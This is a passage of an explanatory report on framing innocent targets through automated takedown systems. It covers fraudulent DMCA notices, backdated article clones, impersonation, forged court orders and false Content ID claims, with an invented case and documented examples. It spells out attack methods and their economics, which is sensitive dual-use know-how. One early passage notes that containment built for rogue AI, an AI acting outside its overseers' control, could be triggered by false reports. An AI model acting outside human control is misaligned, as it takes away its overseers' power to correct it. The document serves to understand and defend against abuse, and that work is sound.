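# False reports and planted evidence that turn automated takedown and containment systems on innocent targets

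## How automatic takedown systems work and where false reports enter

Automatic takedown systems remove content, ban accounts, suspend domain names or disconnect machines when a report or a detector marks a target as harmful. Their operators include social media platforms, search engines, web hosts, domain name sellers and makers of security software for office computers. In automatic containment, the system blocks, suspends or isolates a target before any person has approved the step.

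Companies built automated takedown systems because harmful material arrives faster than staff can review it. An attacker who makes an innocent target look guilty can get a large company to switch it off, and people have done this to business rivals, critics and strangers. Automatic containment could be misused in the same way when it is meant for rogue AI, an AI system acting outside the control of those responsible for it. If the containment mechanism acts on reports, a false one could shut down a harmless system.

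The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a record of each moderation decision. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million such records from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its records as fully automated. X marked almost none that way, although its records show decisions on the same day that users posted the content, which the researchers call implausible. Facebook and Instagram also marked none as fully automated, but their own summary reports describe extensive automation. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the 630 million decisions a person reviewed.

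### From signal to appeal

Take an invented case. Ida sells knitting patterns from a small website. Rolf sells patterns too, and would like her site gone before Christmas.

An automatic takedown starts with a signal from a person or a detector. A person can flag material with a platform's report button, send a notice (a formal and usually legal complaint), or file an abuse report telling a web host or domain seller that a site or machine is doing harm. A detector is software that compares material with known bad examples or scores it for suspicious features. Trujillo and colleagues found that on most large platforms, most actions result from the platform's own searches rather than outside complaints. In Ida's case, her web host receives an abuse report alleging that her checkout page steals card numbers. The host is the recipient, meaning the company or system that receives a report and decides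 whether to act.

The next step is attribution, in which the host works out whom the report concerns by looking up the web address and finding the server and Ida's customer account. This step often goes wrong. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of copyright notices. The services said the most common weak point in the notices they received was the location of the offending material. One said that 7 to 8% of requests concerned material that was not on its servers. Most services removed innocent material along with the rest when they were unsure which part of a page a notice meant.

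Then a rule, a statistical model or an employee makes the decision. Under the rule at Ida's host, a report of card theft leads to suspension if it includes a working web address and a screenshot, as Rolf's does. All other reports wait for staff.

The system then takes Ida's site offline. Other systems might remove one video, record a strike (a violation that counts towards suspension of an account), or disconnect a laptop from a company network. These actions often affect much more than the thing reported, as when Ida loses her whole shop over a report about one page.

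The last step is the appeal. Ida writes to the host, an employee opens the checkout page and finds nothing wrong, and the site returns after three days. Such appeals succeed fairly often. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal procedures and that platforms reversed 30% of them. This is not the error rate for moderation as a whole, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a case. The platforms' figures look far better. In the table that Trujillo and colleagues compiled, platforms put their precision, the share of automated findings of guilt that were correct, at between about 86% and 99.8%. But the platforms assessed their own accuracy, and even 98% precision leaves two million innocent targets in every hundred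 million findings of guilt.

### Error, carelessness and framing

Any decision that an innocent target is guilty is a false positive, but different causes call for different remedies. One of Ida's customers might see an unfamiliar bank logo at the checkout and honestly mistake the page for a fraud. A security firm might over-report carelessly, scanning a million shops and reporting every page with a card form and a recently bought domain without opening any of them. Rolf, however, knows the page is fine. He is framing Ida, which means deliberately making an innocent target look guilty to a system that will act against it.

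In *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing*, Laufer and Grupen (2022) sort reports to public hotlines into categories that include accidental calls, exaggerated reports from people with a real complaint who want priority, and weaponised reports meant to harm a particular person. Exaggerated reports are awkward to classify because a true complaint can include a false detail, and that detail may be what triggers an automated rule.

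The best-known measurements of false reporting do not show how much of it is deliberate. Urban and colleagues reviewed a random sample from 108 million takedown requests, most of them about Google's web search. Nearly 30% were of questionable validity, and one in 25 targeted material that did not match the copyrighted work, which scales up to about 4.5 million requests in six months. Most of the senders were established rights holders or their agents, and the faults look like carelessness. For example, some automated systems kept reporting sites that had already closed. In a separate sample about image search, seven in ten requests raised serious doubts, but a single individual had sent more than half of the sample. The data are over a decade old, and "questionable" includes requests that may have been valid. Nearly every service interviewed had stories of people deliberately gaming the system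 to harass competitors or silence critics, but these stories can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Careless reports help attackers by making deliberate false reports harder to spot. Karaganis, one of the researchers, said in TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* that human senders made more mistakes on average than automated ones, but that automation produced so many requests that meaningful human review became difficult or impossible. A correctly formatted request sent in bad faith can look just like the thousands or millions of others sent with it.

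### Three routes to framing

*SoK* (Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on online harassment, defines false reporting as deceiving a reporting system or an emergency service into acting against a target. The attacker needs no access to the target's account or computer, because the damage is done by the deceived system or service, which has far more power over the target. The survey distinguishes falsified flags from reports backed by doctored evidence. Planted material is a third route.

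A false statement takes the least effort. Rolf tells the host, without evidence, that Ida's checkout steals card numbers. This works when the recipient treats a properly completed complaint as enough reason to act, as some do. Four of the services that Urban and colleagues questioned reported a takedown rate of 100%.

A false report can also include forged evidence. The host's rule requires a screenshot, so Rolf attaches a doctored one. Forged evidence can also fool an automated scanner. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), an analysis of proposals to scan people's own devices for illegal images, describes how an attacker can build harmless-looking content that the scanner mistakes for something on its forbidden list. The attacker sends it to the victim, whose device then reports it. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) had already listed the "red herring" attack, in which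 someone sends junk data to set off false alarms. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) distinguishes attacks that get something malicious past a detector, such as spam, from attacks that make the detector shut out legitimate users, which is what Rolf wants to happen to Ida.

The remaining route is to plant real forbidden material on the target. Rolf puts a card-stealing page on Ida's site, then reports it or waits for a detector to find it. The detector correctly identifies the page, but Ida isn't responsible for it. *Bugs in our Pockets* notes that people already harass journalists by sending them child sexual abuse material and then reporting them to the authorities, and warns that automated reporting could let attackers do this on a larger scale. A careful employee who checks a false statement from Rolf, or compares his faked screenshot with the live page, will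 clear Ida in minutes, but checking planted material will confirm the report. Ida then has to show who put the page there, which is much harder than showing that no such page exists. Planting is usually harder for the attacker too, who needs a way to reach the target and may commit a serious crime just by handling the material.

### When a doubtful report is worth acting on

The recipient rarely knows whether a report is true. Let p be the chance that it is. Ignoring a true report costs the recipient something, and so does acting on a false one. A recipient that wants to keep its expected costs down acts when

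p × (cost of ignoring a true report) > (1 − p) × (cost of acting on a false report).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general version of this standard result about decisions under uncertainty, and shows that it can be optimal to act as if one thing were true even when the opposite is more probable. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose the whole sum if the payment were fraudulent, whereas refusing a legitimate payment would only annoy the customer.

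Suppose that ignoring a real card-stealing page would cost Ida's host 100 units, in angry banks and legal exposure, while wrongly suspending a small customer would cost it 1. If p is the probability that a report is true, the host acts when 100p > 1 − p, or when p exceeds about 1%. Say an employee reads Rolf's report and thinks it has a 5% chance of being true. Ignoring it has an expected cost of 5, and acting on it has an expected cost of 0.95. The host therefore suspends a customer it believes is 95% likely to be innocent, because doing so minimizes its own expected cost.

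But this calculation includes only the host's costs. Ida's lost Christmas sales count only as far as they cost the host money, perhaps through one cancelled subscription. If a wrongful suspension also cost the host 100, the threshold would rise to 50%, and the host would not act on the 5% report.

This helps an attacker, because Rolf can succeed without convincing anyone that Ida is a thief, as long as his report doesn't look almost certainly false. If the host cannot tell his report from the other card-theft reports it receives, p is the share of those reports that are true. If 600 of every 1,000 are true, p for Rolf's report starts at 60%. False reports would have to outnumber true ones by 100 to 1 before the rule stopped benefiting the host.

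The host could check each report before acting, but checking also costs money. At p = 60%, acting without checking has an expected cost of 0.4 units, so a conclusive check is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. At p = 98%, the check has to cost less than 0.02 units. When reporters are more honest overall, the host therefore gains less from checking any one report, and a rare liar is less likely to be caught.

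Whether a false report succeeds depends largely on how closely it resembles real ones. Laufer and Grupen analysed 5,164 call logs from VOICE, a US hotline about crimes by immigrants, which opponents had flooded with spam. Much of the spam was easy to spot because it concerned UFOs and extraterrestrials or consisted of music and silence, and a statistical measure of meaning showed that it differed greatly from the real reports. They warned that language models such as GPT-3 could produce large numbers of reports that resemble real ones. Later models are far more capable, so clumsy wording is no longer a reliable sign of a false report.

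### What an attack costs and what it destroys

The loss-to-cost ratio is the victim's loss divided by what the attack cost the attacker. Suppose Ida sells $600 of patterns a day in December. Three days offline cost her $1,800 in sales, and the appeal takes $200 worth of her time, so she loses $2,000. Rolf's half hour of work and throwaway email address cost him, say, $20. The ratio is 100.

Small changes to the system move this number a lot:

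| Change to the invented case | Ida's loss | Rolf's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $20 | 100 |
| Only one report in five succeeds | $2,000 | $100 | 20 |
| The host restores the site in two hours | $100 | $20 | 5 |
| Both | $100 | $100 | 1 |
| Rolf faces a 1% chance of a $10,000 penalty | $2,000 | $120 | about 17 |

The third and fourth rows assume that a quick restoration also cuts the cost of Ida's time on the appeal to $50. Rolf's cost in the last row includes the $100 expected penalty.

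The ratio measures how cheaply someone can do harm, not how much they profit. A rival who would gain only two or three customers will not attack just because the ratio is high. Many attackers are not after money. Thomas and colleagues stress that ideology, disaffection and a wish for control drive online harassment, so making an attack unprofitable may do little to stop a stalker.

### Speed, scale and predictable rules

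Most of what makes these systems useful to an honest reporter, including their speed, is also useful to Rolf. A host needs to act quickly on a real card-stealing page because the page collects more numbers every hour. TikTok reviewed 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours, according to Social Media Today's coverage of the company's EU report on hate speech for late 2025. A recipient that acts this fast on a true report can do the same with a false one, often before the target has heard of the complaint.

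Google's search service received fewer than 100 takedown requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, according to Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*, an entry in a catalogue of copyright research. Rights holders could not have pursued that many links by letter, but the services that received so many requests could no longer vet them fully. Some services told Urban and colleagues that web forms improved the quality of complaints because senders had to fill in every required field. Others refused to offer forms because they feared forms would help automated senders.

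Predictable rules show both a wronged photographer and an attacker exactly what to supply. Keeping the rules secret is a weak defence. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* applies Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's security must not depend on hiding how it works, and adds that attackers can reverse-engineer a detector in use. If Ida's host stopped telling people that it wants a screenshot, Rolf would probably work it out after a few failed reports, while an honest customer who had seen a real card-stealing page might well give up after one.

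## Fraudulent copyright notices under the DMCA

Section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) is the most precise rule an attacker can study. It lists what a copyright complaint must contain and what an online service should do when one arrives. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes the arrangement as a "grand bargain" between the content industries and internet companies. Services get a safe harbour, meaning protection from most liability for their users' copyright infringement. In return, they must promptly remove infringing material or block access to it once they receive a proper notice, but they don't have to search for it themselves.

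### What each side has to state

Google's *Complaint* (2023), which opened a lawsuit over false notices, lists six requirements for a proper takedown notice. The sender must sign it, identify the copyrighted work, say where the allegedly infringing material is, and give contact details. The sender must also state a good-faith belief that neither the owner, the owner's agent nor the law authorises the use. Finally, the sender must state that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that they may act for the copyright owner.

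The oath therefore covers only the sender's authority to act for the copyright owner. Someone who impersonates a film studio lies under oath, but a studio that owns the film does not, even if it accuses a critic of infringement on flimsy grounds.

Gedlu (2026) reported in *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* that a federal court in Massachusetts had accepted a subjective belief in infringement as enough to meet the good-faith requirement for a takedown notice, even if that belief is unreasonable and self-serving. Gedlu was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented the losing side and plans to appeal.

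After the removal, the person who posted the material can send a counter-notice, a formal reply asking the service to restore it. The US Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains what this involves, and it is more than the complainant had to do:

| | Notice | Counter-notice |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the material infringes | Good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, not sworn | Good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, sworn |
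| Authority to complain | Sworn | Not needed |
| Personal details | Enough for the service to make contact | Name, address and telephone number |
| Courts | Nothing | Consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court |
| Result | Prompt removal | Restoration after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant sues |

A blogger who wants a removed article restored must give their name and address to someone who may be hostile, and make a sworn statement that most people would want a lawyer to read first. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* argues that most people accept the removal even when their material is lawful.

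The wait for restoration can do more damage than the removal. Suppose Rolf, the knitting-pattern seller in the invented case above, sends a copyright notice that takes Ida's shop offline, and her counter-notice reaches the host on Monday 7 December 2026. To stay inside the safe harbour, the host can't restore the shop before 21 December. At $600 a day, Ida loses $8,400 over those two weeks, compared with $1,800 during the three-day suspension in the earlier example. Rolf has spent no more than he did then.

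The statutory timetable applies to material that a host stores for a customer, but Section 512 sets no equivalent procedure for links that a search engine has removed. The search engine therefore decides how to handle an appeal and how quickly. This can take less than 10 business days, but the page's owner may not hear about the removal at all.

A service that wants the safe harbour must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances. The statute doesn't specify how many notices make someone a repeat infringer. If a service counts each unanswered notice as a strike, a writer can lose the whole account after several false notices about single articles. That happened in July 2022 to Mike Burgersburg, who wrote critically about cryptocurrencies on the newsletter service Substack. Masson recounts on the law blog IPilogue that a company had copied Burgersburg's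 articles to its own site, changed the dates and reported the originals. Substack removed the entire blog and later reinstated it.

### Backdated articles

Shreya Tewari studied this method at Lumen, a public database of takedown requests that began at Harvard. The attacker copies a critical article to another site, often one that looks like a news outlet, and gives the copy an earlier date than the original. The attacker then sends a host or search engine a notice claiming that the original infringes the copy. A reviewer who opens both pages finds matching text and a date that supports the complaint. After sending the notice, the attacker deletes the copy, probably so that no version of the story stays online.

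A network of Twitter accounts that supported Tanzania's government used false copyright complaints to get activists' tweets removed. Its operators pasted the tweets into blog posts, backdated the posts, and complained to Twitter that the activists had copied them. Twitter removed the tweets and in two cases suspended the activists' accounts. The network's accounts averaged nine followers, and 166 of them had none, but the operators didn't need an audience because they only had to convince whoever handled copyright complaints at Twitter.

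Once Twitter recognised the scheme, it restored the accounts and referred the network to researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory. The researchers found that one forged blog post was dated 27 September, 2:19 pm, but its source code recorded an edit at 2:21 pm on 2 October. Somebody had apparently changed the date but not the time. The evidence doesn't establish whether the government itself ran the operation.

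Tewari found that almost 34,000 of the notices Lumen received between June 2019 and January 2022 appeared to be deliberately fraudulent. They came from only 30 senders and targeted 550 domain names, mostly news sites. Much of the targeted reporting concerned corruption, sexual harassment or other alleged misconduct by the same set of people.

She identified the notices by their backdating, so the count leaves out every other kind of fraud. No court examined the notices. The count also doesn't measure how much reporting disappeared, because Lumen doesn't record whether recipients acted on the notices, and it holds only those that companies choose to share. There were about 62 notices per domain, so some articles probably drew repeated complaints. Lumen's later post, *A Russian oligarch is still trying to erase himself from the internet*, found that apparently fraudulent notices were still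 arriving.

A 2020 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, summarised in Harvard Law School's *Shine on*, provides better evidence of actual removals. The newspaper found hundreds of cases of backdated copying. In one, somebody took over a blog that a woman in Colorado had long abandoned and filled it with backdated posts in Russian about a businessman with alleged ties to organised crime. Those posts then supported a notice against a genuine investigation of the businessman. After the newspaper's inquiry, Google restored about 52,000 links that had been removed from its search results, so the figure doesn't depend on guessing how recipients responded to notices.

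Some fraudulent notices come from commercial services. Qurium's *Dark Ops Undercovered*, a forensic investigation, links a set of clone sites to Eliminalia, a Spanish company that clients paid to remove unwelcome material about them. In one case, somebody cloned a 2017 investigation by the Chilean outlet CIPER, backdated the clone and filed a notice in January 2020. Another clone targeted a Chilean radio station's article listing doctors who had taken part in torture under Pinochet. Documents leaked in 2023 described Eliminalia's clients as including scammers, spyware companies and convicted criminals, according to a summary on the page of Lumen's *What’s Behind The Unusual DMCA Notices From “Crowdstrike”?*.

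Lumen's *Takedowns* describes a campaign about a Russian Olympian in which several senders each claimed to have written the same article. At most one of them could have been telling the truth. Comparing the notices would easily reveal the problem, but a reviewer who handles each notice separately may never see the others.

### Notices without a copy

An attacker can sometimes get an article removed from search results without forging anything. In spring 2026 *Press Gazette*, a British trade publication about journalism, published an investigation of Clickout Media, a company that had bought news sites and filled them with gambling links. Within days the investigation disappeared from Google's results. A follow-up article in *Search Engine Land* disappeared too.

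Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) examined the notice against the *Press Gazette* article. Its anonymous sender used the name "US Hub" and accused *Press Gazette* of copying an article word for word, images included. The supposed original was an article in The Verge on a related subject with different text, not a backdated copy of the *Press Gazette* article. Anyone who opened the two pages would have seen that the accusation was false.

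*US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026, *Press Gazette*) reports that a June notice in the name of "DRF Corporation" removed another article about Clickout Media. This time the sender cited a Reddit post about an unrelated subject. Google restored both articles after a few days. It hadn't told *Press Gazette* about either removal, and the publication learned of them from search specialists following the story. More than 10,000 requests had come in under the DRF name. Neither *Press Gazette* nor Techdirt could establish who sent the notices. The company under investigation had an obvious motive, but that doesn't prove it sent them.

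It is hard to see why a person who compared the pages would have approved these removals. Google says it uses both manual review and automation, and Techdirt considers it much more willing than most services to reject bad notices. Waugh cites research suggesting that 100 reviewers at Google deal with more than a million requests a day. If people read every request, each reviewer would have about three seconds per request in an eight-hour shift. Automation must therefore handle most of them, although the estimate is second-hand and may count individual links as requests.

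Google declined to comment on the June case. It had said earlier that the vast majority of its DMCA removals came from senders with a record of valid requests. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence of how Google treats senders with no record, and both *Press Gazette* notices appear to have come from names nobody recognized.

Waugh found dozens of freelancers advertising takedown services, some for as little as €20 a request. An anonymous search-industry executive said that the attack takes only some time and automation. An attacker who fails can also try again. People in the industry told *Press Gazette* that several notices often target the same page, sometimes after the search engine has already restored it.

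Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) gives another victim's account. Its author had criticised a public relations firm in an article, and somebody copied the article and used the copy in a false notice. While looking for an explanation, the author found identically worded notices in the names of companies that didn't exist. The DMCA requires contact details, but Google had evidently not checked that the companies were real.

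### Impersonating the real owner

Other attackers impersonate the company that actually owns the copyright. The clearest case involves Bungie, which makes the video game *Destiny 2* and encourages fans to post videos of it on YouTube, within limits.

The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Summary Judgment* (2024) describes how Nicholas Minor, a fan, created email accounts to pose as a Bungie employee and sent YouTube 96 takedown requests about *Destiny 2* material, including videos on Bungie's own channel. Bungie had earlier sent YouTube a genuine notice about a video Minor had kept on his channel for eight years without complaint. Minor thought the notice was fake, but he couldn't get YouTube to explain it or restore the video. He said he sent the requests to draw attention to how opaque the process was.

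YouTube removed videos by well-known *Destiny* creators, and some fans blamed Bungie. The company had to work out who was behind the notices while the people it relied on for publicity were angry with it. In its lawsuit, quoted by GamesRadar+, Bungie alleged that YouTube's process "allows anyone at all to claim to be representing a rights holder". It also alleged that Minor had joined fans' discussions of the takedowns and spread false information there. Minor admitted the impersonation, but these other claims remain allegations.

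On 6 March 2024 the court ruled that Minor had broken section 512(f), which makes people liable for knowing misrepresentations in notices. He didn't oppose the ruling. In June the two sides agreed on a judgment of $8.1 million, as reported in TorrentFreak's *$8.1m Damages Agreed By YouTuber & Bungie For 96 Bogus DMCA Notices*. The sum is $150,000 for each of 54 copyrighted works, so it doesn't measure what the notices cost Bungie or the creators. It also isn't a guide to what other senders will face, since few of them confess. *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases*, a legal commentary, calls the case an easy win because of Minor's admissions and the extreme facts.

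Minor falsely claimed to act for Bungie, the one statement in a notice that the sender must swear to. The threat of perjury didn't stop him, and YouTube had no dependable way to detect the lie from the notice itself. Bungie did own *Destiny 2* and the videos did show it, so a reviewer who compared them with the game would have found a match each time. Only Bungie could readily refute Minor's claim to represent it.

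### Removing competitors in bulk

In a 2023 lawsuit, Google accused two men in Vietnam of using at least 65 Google accounts to send thousands of fraudulent copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. Google said the men appeared to have ties to websites selling printed T-shirts and that their targets were largely rival sellers. It also suspected them of fraud against another half a million addresses but had not finished investigating those.

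According to the complaint, every notice carried a false name. Some senders posed as Amazon, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift or the Philadelphia Eagles. Someone posing as Musk claimed the rights to a T-shirt reading "Pharmacy Technician". Other notices used the name of an invented company whose listed address in Albuquerque was a family home. The homeowner had apparently never heard of the company.

Google's web form asked for a name, an email address, a description of the copyrighted work and the web addresses to remove. Users ticked boxes to make the legal statements and typed their names as signatures. Google acknowledged in the complaint that it often has to rely on what the senders of notices say, because it receives millions of requests a year covering more than 600 million web addresses. A successful notice can remove much or all of a shop's website from search results until the owner gets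 the pages reinstated.

Fraudulent notices appeal to competitors because one account can be used against many targets. The alleged campaign averaged 1,800 web addresses per account. Google's *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* says that the victims lost millions of dollars and thousands of hours of staff time. If "millions" means $5 million, the average loss was about $43 per address. That is a small loss for a single page, but if submitting another address takes a few cents' worth of effort, the victim's loss is still hundreds or thousands of times the attacker's cost. Google's announcement also refers to the removal of "over 100,000 businesses' websites", which is hard to reconcile with its complaint, because the complaint counts individual web addresses and one shop can have thousands of them.

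The defendants never appeared in court, and the judge granted a default judgment on 27 September 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024). The order permanently bans the two men from sending Google false notices, opening Google accounts or using Google's products to promote their sites. Google's complaint had sought damages, but TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers* reports that the company's request for a default judgment asked for no money. Since nobody contested the allegations, no court tested Google's count of fraudulent notices, including the 117,000 figure, or its estimate of the losses.

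### Forged court orders

A copyright notice can't easily remove a negative review or news story that the complainant doesn't claim to have written, but a court order might. Google removes some links when people send it orders finding that a page is defamatory, which gives attackers a reason to forge such orders.

Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, learned of a few fake court orders in 2016 and used Lumen to look for more. Harvard Law School reported that, of 700 orders submitted to Google over four years, he considered close to 200 obviously forged, fraudulent or at least highly suspicious, and that at least 80 of the 700, or about 11%, were outright forgeries. Some people had altered documents in Photoshop. Others had obtained real court orders, but against fake defendants or without telling the actual defendants about the case.

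A clerk can detect a forged order by looking up the case number and finding that no such case exists. The same search won't expose an order that a judge signed but someone obtained by fraud, because the case is real. The recipient would have to investigate the parties to discover the fraud. Volokh relied on Lumen because the copies there included case numbers, which he could look up in the court records.

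Suspected forgers have occasionally been prosecuted. The Texas attorney general prosecuted one company because of Volokh's research, according to Harvard Law School. In California, prosecutors charged a hotel executive with counterfeiting a court seal after someone sent Google an allegedly forged order about a news article. The Berkman Klein Center's *Hotelier and lawyers try using allegedly false court order to stop news* (2019) credits Lumen with aiding in the charge.

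Adam Holland, Lumen's project manager, saw no easy response for companies like Google. They could stop honouring court orders, spend much more on checking each one, or accept more mistakes. Unlike a DMCA notice, an apparent court order doesn't look like one party's side of a dispute, which is presumably why forgers thought it was worth the risk.

*A New Tactic for Copyright Trolls Emerges* (Trendacosta, 2026), published by EFF on 1 December, describes a newer tactic that uses the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal that Congress created in 2020 and that can impose financial penalties. People who face a claim there can opt out, which forces the claimant to go to an ordinary court or give up, but they have to receive the instructions and act before time runs out. Trendacosta warns of a penalty from the board rather than a takedown, whereas a false DMCA notice can remove an article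 without any tribunal hearing the claim.

### How much of this is fraud

In 2016, Urban and colleagues found that 28.4% of takedown requests were questionable and 4.2% were aimed at the wrong material. These are still the most familiar figures, but people sometimes wrongly cite the first as the share of copyright notices that are fraudulent.

The researchers judged notices from their contents and the pages they concerned, so a notice they found doubtful was not necessarily fraudulent. The sender might have left out required information, or the use might have been covered by fair use, the American exception that allows some copying for purposes such as criticism and parody. A studio that objects to a long clip in a film review, for example, may be mistaken but sincere.

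Some notices are abusive even when the ownership claim is true. Waugh describes media outlets in Nicaragua that received copyright complaints after publishing President Daniel Ortega's speeches. The outlets didn't own the recordings, but the complainants were apparently trying to silence criticism. A reviewer who looked only at ownership would side with the complainants.

Fraudulent notices can also fall outside the questionable category. A competent backdated notice identifies a matching text, gives a plausible date and has every required field completed. Minor's notices matched real Bungie footage. Reviewers working from the notices and the pages might well have passed both kinds of notice. The 28.4% is therefore neither an estimate of fraud nor an upper limit on it.

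The later research counts suspicious notices without drawing a random sample of all notices, so it can't replace the 2016 percentages, but it does allow a rough comparison. Tewari's 34,000 notices average nearly 13,000 a year. If Google's "millions" of annual requests meant three million, that would be about 0.4% of them. This covers only one technique and only the notices that reached Lumen, so the true share of fraud is higher by an unknown amount. Even so, backdating fraud probably makes up a small part of the total, and recipients gain least from checking each notice when fraud is rare.

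The risk is very uneven. Research cited by Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, whom Waugh interviewed, suggests that false DMCA requests have targeted a third of journalists working in the global south or in exile. That number could easily be too high if journalists who had received such a request were more likely to take part.

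## False claims in automated copyright matching

When a record label or film studio gives YouTube a copy of a work, the Content ID system searches users' videos for it and makes a claim against each match. Content ID accounted for 99.48% of copyright actions on YouTube in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. A copyright notice affects only the pages its sender lists, but an attacker who registers somebody else's work with Content ID can trigger claims against videos without having to find them.

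### From reference file to appeal

The rights holder supplies a copy of the work, called the reference file. Content ID reduces this file to a fingerprint, a compact summary of its sound or pictures, and compares it with the fingerprints of users' videos. A match with one segment of a video can be enough for a claim.

The rights holder chooses in advance what happens to matching videos. YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims* lists three options: block the videos, track their viewing figures, or run advertisements on them and take the revenue, sometimes sharing it with the uploader. The choice can differ by country. Rights holders chose to take the advertising revenue for over 90% of claims in 2025. For Shorts (YouTube's vertical videos) of one to three minutes, the choice makes little difference to the uploader because YouTube blocks any with an active claim.

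Suppose Ida, the knitting-pattern seller in the invented case, posts a lesson with a fiddle tune she composed and recorded. Rolf has registered a copy of the recording as his own. Content ID matches the lesson to Rolf's copy, and he starts to collect the lesson's advertising revenue.

Ida can dispute the claim, but Rolf reviews her dispute. YouTube's transparency report for the second half of 2023 sets out the steps. Rolf has 30 days to release the claim or reinstate it, and if he does nothing, it lapses. If he reinstates it, Ida can appeal. He then has seven days to drop the claim or send YouTube a formal removal request, which moves the dispute from YouTube's own system to the DMCA procedure. If Rolf had blocked the video, Ida might have been able to skip the first round and appeal immediately. YouTube holds the advertising revenue during a dispute and later pays it to the winner, so a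 false revenue claim is most profitable when nobody disputes it.

A claim affects one video and usually doesn't affect the account. A valid removal request takes the video down and puts a strike on the account, so Ida risks more by appealing than by letting Rolf keep the money. Rolf can also delay the removal by seven days, which gives Ida time to cancel her appeal and avoid the strike. Of the 81,833 appeals that failed in the second half of 2023, only 13,486 ended in a removal. In the other five-sixths of cases, the uploader cancelled the appeal or the video was gone before any removal. Some of these uploaders presumably realised they had no case, but others may have had a good case and decided the risk was too great.

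### What a match can't prove

A match shows that two recordings are alike, but not who owns them. In Ida's case, the fingerprinting works correctly, since the two recordings are the same. YouTube acknowledges that it can't determine whether a claimant holds the copyright.

Honest claimants also get ownership wrong. A musician may register a song containing a beat that is licensed to many other musicians. A talk show may register an episode that includes a clip from a guest's film, and Content ID then makes a claim against the film-maker's own upload. In a well-known example, a news channel supplied Content ID with public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover, and the system made claims against NASA and other channels that had used the footage.

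A YouTube team uses software and manual review to look for reference files like these. When it finds one, it asks the rights holder to remove the file or cut out the problem segment, and it deletes the file if nobody answers. This works well for files that cause obvious trouble, but a stolen song by a little-known band looks much like a legitimate one.

Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune*, tested Content ID by uploading several thousand videos in private mode. It flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The researchers considered the matching technology advanced. They blamed the wrongful claims on "copyright trolls", and the imbalances in general mainly on YouTube's rules about who gets access.

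The first 45% is the error rate for music that nobody should have been able to claim. It isn't the error rate for all Content ID claims, most of which are probably for commercial music that somebody does own. This kind of test also can't show whether a claimant knew the claim was false.

### YouTube's figures for 2025

YouTube's report for the whole of 2025, as TorrentFreak summarised it, gives these totals:

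| Content ID, January to December 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes resolved for the uploader | 67.42% |
| Claims released after a dispute (estimate) | about 8.66 million |

The estimate in the last row is 67.42% of disputed claims, or one in 289 of all claims. Including successful appeals would raise it slightly. In the second half of 2023, appeals led to 97,175 releases on top of the 2.78 million that followed disputes, an increase of 3.5%. Uploaders have won most disputes for years. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* put the share they won at 60% for the first half of 2021, and it reached 70% in 2024.

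An uploader "wins" a dispute when the claimant releases the claim or fails to answer within 30 days, so the 8.66 million is not the number of false claims and the 0.35% is not the system's error rate. A record label with a valid claim may miss the deadline or decide that a video with 200 views isn't worth the trouble. Conversely, a fraudulent claimant who reinstates every claim is counted as the winner of each dispute that the uploader doesn't appeal.

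The larger unknown is how many of the 2.49 billion undisputed claims were wrong. If 1% were, that would be 24.9 million claims, nearly three times the number released after disputes. Many people with a valid objection probably don't file a dispute. EFF argued in a paper quoted in Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online* that people who depend on YouTube for their audience avoid anything that might endanger their accounts, and would rather lose the revenue or edit lawful material out of their videos.

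YouTube tries to measure deliberate abuse of its public web form, which anyone can use to request a removal. In 2025, its reviewers judged more than 6% of these requests to be likely false assertions of ownership. The rate of attempted abuse was more than ten times that of all its other removal tools. Uploaders sent about 267,000 counter-notices, equal to 9.9% of web form removals, so there were about 2.7 million removals through the form. If there were that many requests, 6% would be at least 160,000 attempts that reviewers caught, not counting any they missed.

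### MediaMuv

The best-documented fraud of this kind brought in more than $23 million. The *Plea Agreement* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2022) sets out what Webster Batista Fernandez, one of the two men behind it, admitted.

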